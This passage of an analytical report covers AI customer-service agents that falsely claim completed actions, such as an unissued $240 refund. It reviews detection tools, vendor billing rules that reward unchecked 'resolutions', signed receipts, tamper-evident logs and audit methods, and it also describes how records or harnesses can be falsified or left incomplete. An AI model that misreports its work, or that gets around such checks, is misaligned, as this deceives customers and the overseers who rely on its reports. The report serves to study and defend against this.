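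Maxwell tested the software on two sets of replies. The first had 250 prepared cases, and the software classified 93.2% of them correctly. It caught 118 of the 122 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 13 of the 128 good replies. Maxwell wrote or labeled many of these cases, and 100 of them came from chat models that had no tools.

The second set, which is closer to real use, had 60 replies from agents connected to working tool servers, with deliberate faults such as errors and crashes. The software caught 25 of the 26 false claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 good replies. The claim it missed was a promise to try again, which is consistent with a classifier designed to look for completed actions. Seven of the 13 false alarms were honest reports of failure, of the form "attempted X, but failed". The other six involved tools whose names the software didn't recognize, which a company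 could fix by registering them.

False alarms matter because most messages are true. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 closing messages are false, roughly the rate in the tau2-bench runs. At the error rates from the second test, the software would stop about 58 of them, along with about 360 good messages. At the error rates from the first test, it would stop about 95 good messages. The figure of 360 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because the second test had so many faults. Maxwell accepts false alarms because each leads to only one rewrite, while a missed false claim can corrupt a company's records. The check takes 9 to 18 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Still, a company would want to know whether the rewrites stay accurate, since a model might replace a truthful message about a failure with something vaguer after the software stops it.

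Maxwell founded Roll Solo, the company that distributes the software's models, and ran the tests alone, so someone else needs to repeat them. The paper also describes a limit that tuning will not remove. If the tool itself wrongly reports success, the software keeps a valid record of a refund that never happened, and the message goes out. Shops whose own code discards error messages would have this problem. The deploying company can catch the error by checking the ledger through its own account with the processor.

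### Checking the record before trying again

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested that kind of look-up in August. They call their method *verify-before-retry*. It deals with calls whose outcome is uncertain, such as a refund request that times out:

1. The software sends the request with an idempotency key.
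2. If the tool clearly reports success or failure, the software accepts the report.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the software waits and then checks whether the intended result is in the system of record.
4. If the result is there, the software reports success. If it is definitely missing, the software sends the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the software waits and checks again, up to a set limit.

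The test used simulated tools and one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 runs. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The comparison agent simply retried after an error. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out, it repeated an action in 72% of the account runs and 76% of the invoice runs. With verify-before-retry, both figures fell to 20%. Success on the account task rose from 64% to 100%, while success on the invoice task was already close to 100%.

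The comparison somewhat favors the method. The simple agent had instructions not to check the records or use idempotency keys, so part of the improvement may come from the keys alone. A separate, smaller test included a version that checked the record but never retried. That version succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for the simple agent, and it produced the fewest duplicates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking the record, and the retry may add little.

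The agents scored 100% on the account task while duplicating actions in up to 20% of runs, although the task called for exactly one welcome message. The written test for success covers only the account's status and activation date, not the number of messages. A refund check with the same flaw would confirm that the order had a $240 refund but miss a duplicate.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did not measure what the agents told anyone. Their procedure, as printed, also returns "failure" when the last check is inconclusive, so an agent that passed this on could tell a customer that a refund had failed when it had gone through. The software needs a third result, "not yet known". A company could then hold the agent's reply until the look-up finds the ledger entry, rather than sending it as soon as the tool responds.

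### Checking an action before it runs

Neither method would stop the agent from sending a refund that nobody had approved. To prevent that, a system has to check the action before the tool call. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a system that does this, JevAct, which dates from October.

JevAct first uses a language model to turn the company's policy into two kinds of test. The model writes short pieces of code for requirements that can be checked against the tool records, such as a date or an amount, and yes-or-no questions for those that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. Whenever the agent proposes to change a record, the code runs and a second model, Kev, gives a probability for each answer. An answer counts against the proposal only if Kev gives the requirement a 5% or lower probability of being met. If JevAct finds a violation,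 it returns the proposal to the agent with the reason.

In the $240 case, the code could compare the amount with the shop's $200 limit and look for a supervisor's entry. If there was none, the refund would not go out on the first attempt. It might go out on the third attempt, because after two revisions JevAct lets the next proposal through without a check to avoid blocking the agent forever. A shop could reasonably choose to block refunds instead.

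JevAct also checks *hand-offs*, where the agent gives up or passes the customer to a person, for troubleshooting steps that the agent should have tried first. This check was active only in the telecom tests on tau2-bench, where all eight agents improved. Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 39.5% of the tasks in all three runs to solving 80.7%. The airline results were mixed:

| Agent | Solved at least once in three runs: without JevAct | With JevAct | Solved in all three runs: without JevAct | With JevAct |
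|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 66% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 90% | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 90% | 68% | 66% |

There are only 50 airline tasks, so two percentage points is one task, and several of these differences mean little. GPT-4.1's improvement is large enough to take seriously. In a single-run test with that model, the full system raised success from 50% to 72%, and the code checks alone raised it to 68%. Telling the agent to reconsider every change, without checking anything, left success at 50%. But with gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering every change helped as much as the full system did, so that model may benefit more from the chance to reconsider than from the results of the checks.

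The telecom gains are also less secure than they look. When the researchers replaced the model that played the customer, the improvement disappeared.

A more basic limitation is that JevAct checks proposed actions against the policy, and a wrong action can comply with it. In a sample of 101 incorrect calls, 42 failed none of the questions. For example, a mistaken refund of $2.40 is well under the $200 limit and needs no approval. JevAct also doesn't check the closing message, so an agent could skip the refund and still tell the customer it was issued.

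Kev's answers cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, and Maxwell's software runs without a graphics card. Setting up the rules for each tool takes engineering time, but running the checks costs very little, so the price per conversation is unlikely to be the reason if companies don't use them.

### How a conversation comes to count as resolved

Vendors compete on the *resolution rate*, the share of conversations the agent resolves without a human. Some also charge per resolution. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that, in a survey of 830 decision makers, 18.7% of enterprises used pricing tied to outcomes of some kind. The definition of a resolution therefore affects both the vendor's advertising and its income.

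Fin charges $0.99 per resolution. It counts a *confirmed resolution* when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and an *assumed resolution* when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Twenty-four hours of silence counts as leaving. According to Fin's help page, assumed resolutions include customers who leave frustrated with the answer, unless the agent detects the frustration and escalates. Fin doesn't charge if the agent's last message was a clarifying question.

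Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Help Agent, according to its *Agentforce Pricing*. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, got the detailed rules from Prasad Raje, who runs the product. A resolution requires at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. Either the session must also end without an escalation or the feedback must be explicitly positive. Silence counts as success after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. On another page, Salesforce promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but this holds only for customers who say they are unhappy before they leave. When asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next."

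Zendesk has stricter rules for conversations in which the customer goes silent. Since May 18, 2026, it has sorted conversations its agent worked on into three groups. An *assisted escalation* is one that a human finished. A *contained resolution* is one where the customer asked for nothing more. A *verified resolution* must also pass a check by a language model, which reads the text after 72 hours without a follow-up. Only verified resolutions use up the deploying company's paid allowance. Before May, Zendesk also combined a 72-hour wait with an AI evaluation, which had to confirm that the bot's response was relevant.

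Zendesk doesn't publish a price for the new tiers. Robylon (2026), a rival vendor, put Zendesk's rate at $1.50 per resolution for customers who commit in advance, but that may not apply to every contract. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* doesn't give a price either. Sierra agrees with each customer beforehand on what counts as an outcome.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | If the customer goes silent | If a human takes over |
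|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Resolved after 24 hours | Charge only if the company set up the handoff as part of a procedure |
| Salesforce | $2 | Resolved after 2 hours in chat or 10 minutes by phone | No charge, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive |
| Zendesk | By contract | After 72 hours, a language model decides | No charge |
| Sierra | By contract | By contract | No charge in most cases |

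Zendesk does not charge for conversations that a human finishes, which is fair to the buyer, who has already paid for the human. But this also means that the vendor earns nothing when its agent reports that it needs help. Intercom charges for its agent, Fin, when a company has set up a procedure to end in a handoff. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* justifies this on the grounds that a handoff with context can be the right result for the business. The buyer then pays twice for one conversation, but the vendor has less to gain from keeping the customer away from a person.

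Under Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, a conversation doesn't count as resolved if the agent creates a work item, a kind of ticket. This rule could reward false claims, because an agent that opens a ticket scores no resolution, while one that only says it opened a ticket could score one if Atlassian's language-model judge accepts the answer as complete.

### Billing for a refund that never happened

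Suppose that at noon on Monday the agent tells a customer that a $240 refund has been approved and processed, but never calls the refund tool. The customer is pleased and closes the window. The conversation counts as resolved at two o'clock under Salesforce's rules and at noon on Tuesday under Fin's. On Thursday, Zendesk's language model reads a conversation in which a customer asked for a refund, appeared to get one and didn't complain. Nothing in that conversation shows that the refund was never issued, so the model would probably approve it as resolved.

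All three deadlines pass before a refund would normally arrive, so the customer can't yet know that the money is missing. If the customer had written "Ok thanks" before leaving, the conversation would count as a confirmed resolution for Fin, even though the customer would have been responding to the message without having received the money.

Fin reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a different billing period. The rule doesn't mention a customer who phones or starts a new chat two weeks later. If the agent then repeats its claim, the new conversation could count as a second resolution.

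The shop is still charged if it notices the error before the customer does. Intercom had said at an event that a reply from a human colleague would stop the charge, but it corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its own forum. Only a request for help from the customer stops it. If a shop employee spotted the missing refund and wrote to apologize, the shop would still pay $0.99 for the false confirmation.

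The fee is small compared with the $240. The larger effect is that the false confirmation raises the resolution rate. A vendor that tunes its agent to improve that rate can't tell a refund from a convincing message about one unless it also checks the records. Salesforce's *Conversation Billing Outcome DMO*, which documents the data kept for each charge, lists the customer's last feedback, a flag for escalation, and the start and end of the billing window, but no field for whether the refund arrived.

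### Whether the market keeps vendors honest

A vendor that checks its own agent chooses the test, the measure and which results to publish. Fin advertises an average resolution rate of 67% and a "hallucination rate" of about 0.01%, which it defines as the share of responses that are incorrect or made up. That should include false confirmations. But Fin's guide doesn't explain how the rate was measured, so a reader can't tell whether anyone looked at customers' orders to check what the agent said.

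Zendesk changed its headline measure, the automated resolution rate, in May. The rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 40 of 100 conversations are verified, 20 are contained, 30 go to a human and 10 are small talk, the old rate is 40% and the new one is 60%, though the agent has done nothing differently. Some of the added 20 failed Zendesk's own check. Zendesk warned customers that the rate would rise, reports the two groups separately and recalculated up to two years of past data. It also still charges only for verified resolutions. But a buyer who sees only the headline figure will get a better impression of the agent than before.

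*Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, an article on a site for Salesforce developers, warns that people start to game a measure once money depends on it, and so advises buyers to ask who decides what counts as resolved and to get the definition in writing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* likewise predicts "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math."

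Vendors answer that their customers can protect their own interests. Sierra argues that payment by outcome aligns its interests with its customer's, because it earns money only when it completes a task under criteria both have accepted. Fin tells buyers to run their own trials rather than rely on demonstrations, and to use the same real conversations and scoring rules for every vendor. A vendor whose agent keeps making things up will also lose the contract at renewal. Zendesk warns that a bot without true resolutions means "scaling false success quickly", which suggests that vendors expect buyers to care whether resolutions are real.

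Each of these answers has some merit. A contract could state that a refund conversation counts as resolved only when the payment ledger shows the refund, which would give the vendor a direct financial reason to prevent false confirmations. Sierra's arrangement could include such a term. Salesforce's published rules don't include one. If a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce offers session counts and transcripts, which can show that it applied its rules correctly but not that the customer got the money. Mansfield, a consultant who advises software buyers, urges them to negotiate the price and terms, and also notes that resolutions come in prepaid packs of at least 1,000, so a buyer may be arguing over money it has already spent.

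A buyer's trial can work very well, but only if the buyer checks the orders afterward. Zendesk's usage reports let a company trace each resolution to a ticket and see why it got its label, but they too are useful only if the company then compares the ticket with its ledger.

The risk of losing repeat business pushes vendors to fix the faults that buyers notice. A rude or slow bot gets complaints the same day. Complaints about a missing refund arrive weeks later, perhaps by phone or through the customer's bank, and the shop may never connect them with the agent. A dissatisfied shop also needs another vendor to switch to. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), which would put two of the four vendors in the table under one owner.

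### When the deploying company gains from silence

The deploying company keeps watch on the vendor as its customer, but it also has its own interests. Whether those interests favor a check depends on who loses from the agent's false claim.

If the agent invents a supervisor's approval and sends the $240, the shop loses the money, so it has a strong reason to compare refunds with approvals and to put a check like JevAct in front of the payment tool. If the agent instead announces the refund but never sends it, the shop keeps the $240 until the customer notices. Some customers will complain or ask their bank to reverse the original charge, which may cost the shop more than the refund would have. Others will forget, especially if the sum is small. The shop also saves the cost of having an employee handle the conversation.

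Companies therefore probably build good defenses against paying out money by mistake and weaker ones against failing to pay money they owe. This is an inference from incentives, not a measured result, and it won't hold everywhere. A bank or a subscription business that depends on keeping its customers for years has much more to lose from a broken promise than a shop whose customers buy once. Many companies would also want to pay what they owe.

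The vendor has a different interest, because it collects the same fee whether the agent falsely claimed an approval or a refund. It does not lose the $240 or, in most cases, the customer who was waiting for it. Its risk is that the deploying company finds out. A vendor may therefore care less than the shop about an unauthorized refund, and more than the shop about a missing refund that is likely to become a public embarrassment.

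Under some contracts, both companies could even gain from an agent's false report. Sierra lists "a saved cancellation" among the outcomes that a deploying company might pay for. If an agent tells a subscriber that it has canceled a subscription but hasn't, the account stays active and the monthly payments continue. If the contract measured saved cancellations by counting active accounts, this would count as a success and the deploying company would pay the vendor for it. Only the subscriber would have a reason to object, after being told that nothing more needed to be done.

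A company can also instruct its agent to make a false statement, as in the benchmark task where the agent must say that a denied refund is with the finance department. An internal review that checked whether the agent followed its instructions would find nothing wrong. Checking the statement against the finance department's queue would show that it was false, but the company that wrote the instruction would have to order that check.

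## The case for signed records, and what a log can prove

Every check in the previous section uses records that the vendor or the deploying company keeps, and either company could alter them before anyone else looked. Supporters of signed records want to make that impossible. If every action left a record that neither the agent nor the companies behind it could forge, a customer, a bank or a regulator could check the agent's claims directly. Who tested the agent and who paid the tester would then matter much less.

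*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares such records with those of notaries and court reporters, who are present at an event but independent of the people whose acts they record. The technology is old and cheap. It is harder to choose who signs and to deal with actions that nobody recorded.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If a shop gives a customer the hash of a refund record today and alters the record next month, the altered record's hash won't match the one the customer has.

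A *digital signature* shows who vouched for a record. The signer has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. Only the private key can make the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record, but not that the record is true.

Signing each record would not stop someone from deleting one. A *hash chain* makes most deletions visible, because each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone removes the 40th record, the hash stored in the 41st no longer matches the record before it. But someone can cut off the newest records, which leaves a shorter chain with every link intact. Whoever keeps the chain can also change an old record and recalculate the later hashes.

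Both tricks fail if an outsider already has a copy of the latest hash. A public *append-only log*, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, gives everyone such a copy. Certificate Transparency works this way. Since 2013, its logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates, which tie websites' names to their encryption keys.

Each log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash stands for the whole log. With this structure, called a *Merkle tree*, proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. According to MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, a browser also stores the last summary hash it received and requests proof that the log behind the newest hash only adds entries to the earlier log.

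*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar system built for AI agents. The system chains an agent's actions together, groups them into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. In tests it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. It added about 48 millionths of a second to each action, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions.

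Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their system protects *integrity* (nobody has altered the recorded entries) but does not ensure *completeness* (the log contains every relevant event), because an action may never reach the recorder. It also cannot guarantee that new entries are true once someone has taken control of the machine that writes them.

### Receipts signed by the agent's own software

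The simplest design gives the signing key to the software that runs the agent. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presented one in March. When the model requests a tool, the software makes the call, writes a *receipt* and gives the model the result along with the receipt's number. The receipt contains:

- an identification number and the tool's name
- a hash of the request and a hash of the tool's output
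- the number of results, and key facts such as a sender or a price
- the time of the call and how long it took
- a signature

The model never receives the key, so it can't make up a valid receipt for a refund call that didn't happen. It must also label each claim in its reply with the kind of source behind it and the number of the matching receipt. A checker then compares the claim with the receipt.

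Basu tested the checker on 1,800 prepared replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The checker caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls, 91.3% of the false reports that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of the wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but each of the six kinds of error had the same number of cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%.

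The result for invented calls may not apply to refunds. In the test, each invented call came with an identifier that didn't exist, so looking it up exposed the error. An agent that writes "your refund has been processed" gives no identifier unless it follows the labeling instruction, which models followed about 85% to 92% of the time. The checker treats any unlabeled reply as unsupported, which is cautious but would also flag true confirmations.

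The type of signature is a more serious limitation. Basu uses a method called HMAC, in which the same secret key makes and checks signatures. Anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, so a vendor that let an insurer verify its receipts would also be letting the insurer write them. The vendor itself can write any receipt it likes, so although the design protects a company from its model's mistakes, it doesn't protect customers from the company.

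The printed signing formula also leaves out the result count and the key facts. Someone could change "240" to "24" in those fields of the receipt without invalidating the signature, although anyone with the original output could use the output hash to detect the change.

Maxwell's software uses public-key signatures and keeps the signing key in a proxy outside the agent's process, but the company under scrutiny would normally run both the agent and the proxy. Figuera surveyed seven other designs and found that in most of them, the agent's platform or a gateway run by the agent's operator similarly holds the key. Signet, an open-source project, is a partial exception because the server that receives a call also signs its response, though Figuera does not credit it for this in the comparison table.

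The table compares three designs. It assumes that the vendor runs the agent and the proxy.

| Who signs | Example | Who could forge a receipt for the $240 refund | Who could leave one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software running the agent | Basu | The vendor, or anyone with the key to check receipts | The vendor |
| A proxy outside the agent's process | Maxwell | The vendor | The vendor |
| The service that receives the call | Figuera | The payment processor | The payment processor, or the operator of the public log |

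### Receipts signed by the payment processor

Figuera's own design, Sello, has the called service sign. In a draft dated May 30, 2026, Figuera describes an owner who deploys an agent, the services it calls and one or more public logs. In the refund example, the shop would be the owner and the payment processor the service:

1. The agent receives an authorization token, a signed file that lets it call the processor. The token includes the shop's public encryption key, and the signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
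2. The agent sends the refund request with the token. The processor checks the token, then makes or refuses the refund.
3. The processor writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the outcome and the time.
4. The processor encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
5. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
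6. Later, the shop asks the log for every receipt linked to the token. It checks the proofs and signatures and decrypts the contents.

A vendor that deletes or rewrites its own logs still can't forge the processor's signature. On a laptop, creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt is less than half a kilobyte.

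Sello only partly fulfils the promise that anyone could check a claim. Only the shop can decrypt the receipts, so a customer or an insurer would still need its cooperation. The receipt contains a hash of the request rather than the request itself, so the shop needs a copy of the original to tell a $240 refund from a $2.40 one.

Figuera considers actions that produce no receipt to be the most fundamental limitation. If the agent calls no service, the log stays empty, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere the log doesn't cover. This matters less for detecting false completion claims. If the agent says it made a refund and the processor signs a receipt for every call, a missing receipt is good evidence that the claim is false.

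But that evidence depends on the log's operator returning everything it has. If the operator returned only ten of twenty matching receipts, those ten would still pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its list is complete, that the owner could download the whole log, or that services could publish each receipt in several logs. The current version of Sello has no built-in guarantee of completeness.

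A service could also conspire with the agent's operator to sign a false receipt. Figuera responds that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt would stand out if the others had none. That would help with a travel booking that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank, but not with a refund that involves only the processor.

Adoption is the most immediate problem. Figuera writes that "in 2026, that adoption is zero." Services have no reason yet to sign receipts, since a bank will credit a refund with or without one. Certificate Transparency has an advantage here because browsers check whether a website's certificate is in a log, which gives the issuer a reason to put it there.

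### Tying a receipt to the sentence

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. For example, a vendor required to show evidence of one customer's $240 refund could produce the receipt for another customer's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to prevent this. Its system records a sentence's exact position in the agent's answer, the source passage behind the sentence and the ordered list of events that led up to it. The system then combines these records into one hash, so replacing any of them changes the hash.

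The system caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap a claim, a source or a run. Removing any one of its checks cut detection of the corresponding kind of swap to between 1.6% and 6.3%. Storing a citation next to a separate log caught only 18% of swapped claims. The main tests used questions about documents rather than customer-service actions, but the same kind of link could connect a confirmation message to a tool call.

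The design depends on the company running the agent to record events honestly. Whether a receipt is valid is also a separate question in this design from whether the evidence supports the sentence. In another test, the system rejected all 144 receipts that the researchers had tampered with, but a simple word-matching check accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. For the $240 refund, a valid receipt could tie the word "approved" to an automatic eligibility check, even though no supervisor had approved it.

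### What a claim must specify before anyone can check it

A receipt is evidence for a claim, so somebody has to decide what the claim means and which evidence would settle it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow a method from financial auditing. They call a claim *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the records:

1. The policy, including which version applies.
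2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records needed to check it, who writes each one, and a way to obtain them.
4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "A supervisor approves every large refund" fails this test. An auditable version would be that every refund above $200 the agent issued in November had a supervisor's prior approval for that order and amount, under version 3 of the shop's refund policy. The claim would list the processor's ledger and the shop's approval system as evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that a legal duty to keep logs, such as Article 12 of the EU AI Act, is not enough because it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

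The verdict can take three forms:

- *Contradicted*: the records show at least one action within the claim's scope that broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records capture every action within the scope, and each action followed the policy.
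- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor must name the record that is missing.

One unapproved refund would contradict the claim about November. Supporting the claim requires finding every refund and matching each to an approval. A company can therefore keep many accurate records and still fail to prove that its agent always followed the rule.

### Why a signed log of one's own is not enough

Zhao and colleagues add three conditions that agents make harder to meet. The first is coverage, which usually requires a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. The second is that each approval must apply to the details of the action, so approval for a $24 refund doesn't authorize a $240 refund. The third is that the records must be complete as well as unaltered.

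The coverage condition is needed because valid signatures don't show that a log is complete. Suppose the agent's signed log contains two refunds, both with a supervisor's approval. Those may be the only refunds, or the agent may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, and every signature is valid.

An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there was a third refund and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. More signatures can't help, because the company would be signing the same incomplete set of entries in both cases.

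The formal version of this argument assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents them. A false completion claim is an invented action, so the assumption excludes the most relevant case. But the reasoning still works. If a company can write "refund issued" in its own log whether or not it issued one, only the payment ledger can show whether it did.

How much independence a record needs depends on who is being audited. In Zhao and colleagues' example, other teams at the same firm run the independent systems, which may be enough for a manager checking the team behind the agent. Likewise, the shop's approval system is independent of the vendor but not of the shop, so a regulator auditing the shop could not rely on it alone to support a claim that a supervisor had approved the refund.

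Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they cite an experiment that illustrates it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents. The software that runs such an agent's model and tools, called the *harness*, also writes the record of what happened. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

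That half of the result was predictable, since a hash chain detects changes made after a record is written, and these records were false from the start. The other, more informative half came from a separate process that the harness could not control. This process logged messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed. Comparing its log with the original records exposed all 28 faults.

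The method also did well in harder tests. With its rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. On another set, it detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals when it used only the exceptions written beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and the researchers reduced them from 37 to one by adding exceptions after reading the records.

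Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls from its saved records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

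One experiment resembles the case of the shop whose code discards an error and reports success to the model. The researchers had the harness change a failed test result into a pass before the model received it, so the log of the model's messages contained the same falsehood. But the log of programs recorded the original test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For a refund, the payment ledger would have to show the real result, because a log of the model's messages would contain the false success.

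The outside log is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model developer's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly. An auditor of a customer-service agent could do the same if the model developer kept copies and agreed to share them. The comparison would confirm what the model wrote and received, but not whether the money moved.

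### Actions that no log contains

Records also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a system that permits a $450 refund just before its database crashes. The refund goes out, but the crash erases the last few seconds of records. The remaining hash chain is shorter but still valid, so nothing in it shows that the record of the refund is missing.

Shaw reproduced this fault by letting a database confirm each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs with crashes, the system lost seven decisions that it had already sent to the software requesting them, but every chain still passed verification. Shaw also caused 13 kinds of failure in the normal version, which saves the record before it answers. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, no decision that the system had returned was missing.

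The safer version is slower. On the laptop Shaw used, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer company, which would be enough for many shops. It also records only that an action was permitted, not that it was carried out. In 287 cases, the system recorded a decision but the requesting software never got an answer, so an auditor who treated each recorded permission as a completed refund would count some refunds that never happened.

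*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering every entry at the points where an agent acts, so that a jump from 40 to 42 reveals a missing entry. This works only at points that someone monitors. If an agent can also issue refunds by an unmonitored route, those refunds aren't numbered, so the log shows no gap.

An auditor with several incomplete logs can at least estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting hidden populations. Suppose the agent's log contains 80 actions, a gateway's log contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The agent's log then includes 48 of the gateway's 60 actions, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all actions, the total is about 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

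Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this while shutting down parts of the logging system. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, but the method needed a record of the final state of the database and of outgoing messages. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the same 277 runs. Theodoro also excluded 23 other runs because of data problems. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the method met the study's 90% target.

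The estimate can also go badly wrong without any visible sign, for example when the logs are more likely to lose one kind of action than another. It also gives only a total, so an estimate that about eight refunds are missing from the logs may justify an investigation but can't show whether a particular customer's refund went through.

### Verdicts on the $240 refund

Checking the sentence "Your refund of $240 has been approved and processed" takes two tests. The approval system must contain a supervisor's entry for this order and amount, dated before the refund. Ten business days after the message, the ledger must also contain a $240 refund against this customer's charge, with the status "succeeded".

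The table gives the verdicts when the vendor is under audit and the shop provides the approval records.

| Evidence | Was it approved? | Was it processed? | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the records agree | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The approval is on record, but a complete ledger has no refund | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The refund is in the ledger, but the approval appears only in the chat log and a complete approval system has no entry | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted |
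| The refund is in the ledger, but the approval system's log is missing | Undecidable | Supported | Undecidable |

The word "complete" matters in the second and third rows. If the shop uses two payment processors, a refund missing from one ledger may appear in the other, so the auditor has to check both. The auditor also has to confirm that the export covers the right account and dates.

In the third row, the chat log might contain the line "My supervisor has just approved this." That is the agent's own statement, so it can't count as evidence of the approval. Even a supervisor's click in the chat window would not be enough if the policy required an entry in the approval system. Zhao and colleagues treat an email the same way if a user confirmed it in the agent's interface but the permission server had no matching approval.

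In the last row, the auditor can't conclude that the agent invented the approval, because the supervisor's entry may have been in the lost log. The auditor should report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure. Calling the claim "undecidable" is fair to an honest company, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to lose its logs, since "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty. A buyer could settle this with a contract that treats any claim the vendor can't support as a failure.

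The verdict can also depend on when the auditor checks. If the shop's balance is too low to cover a card refund, Stripe keeps the refund pending, and it fails if the balance is still too low after 45 days. An auditor who accepted "pending" as processed could support the claim in the second week and have to reverse the verdict in the seventh.

### Refunds and callbacks

For a refund, the payment processor already keeps a record that the agent doesn't write. The shop can look it up without any new signing system, and the customer's bank can often trace the refund by its reference number. A signed receipt would be more useful to an insurer or a corporate client that has no access to the shop's account, if the shop agreed to decrypt the receipt.

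Other actions have weaker outside records. If an agent says it has canceled an order, the entry is in the shop's own database. A warehouse or delivery company may have a record that the goods went out anyway, but this would show only that the cancellation failed, and only after the goods had left. A supervisor's approval may have no record outside the shop.

A promised callback is even harder to verify, because until the call is due, the only evidence is a ticket or a scheduled call in the shop's own system. The phone company will have a record of the call if it takes place, but not of a promise the shop didn't keep. The customer knows nobody called, but can't tell whether the agent never opened a ticket or an employee ignored it.

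A shop could create an outside record by having a separate ticketing company email the customer whenever a ticket opens. The email would prove that the ticket existed, though not that anyone would act on it.

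## The case for an independent evaluator

Ledgers and receipts expose a false confirmation only if somebody compares them with what the agent told the customer. The vendor and the shop hold most of these records, and both can gain from not checking them. Supporters of independent evaluation therefore argue that counterparties, such as insurers and banks, need a check by someone with no stake in the result.

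Even an honest vendor has to decide which cases to test, what counts as "processed" and when to stop looking for faults, and it is tempted to make each decision in its own favor. An outside check can also help a good vendor, because praise from a disinterested tester is more credible than the vendor's own.

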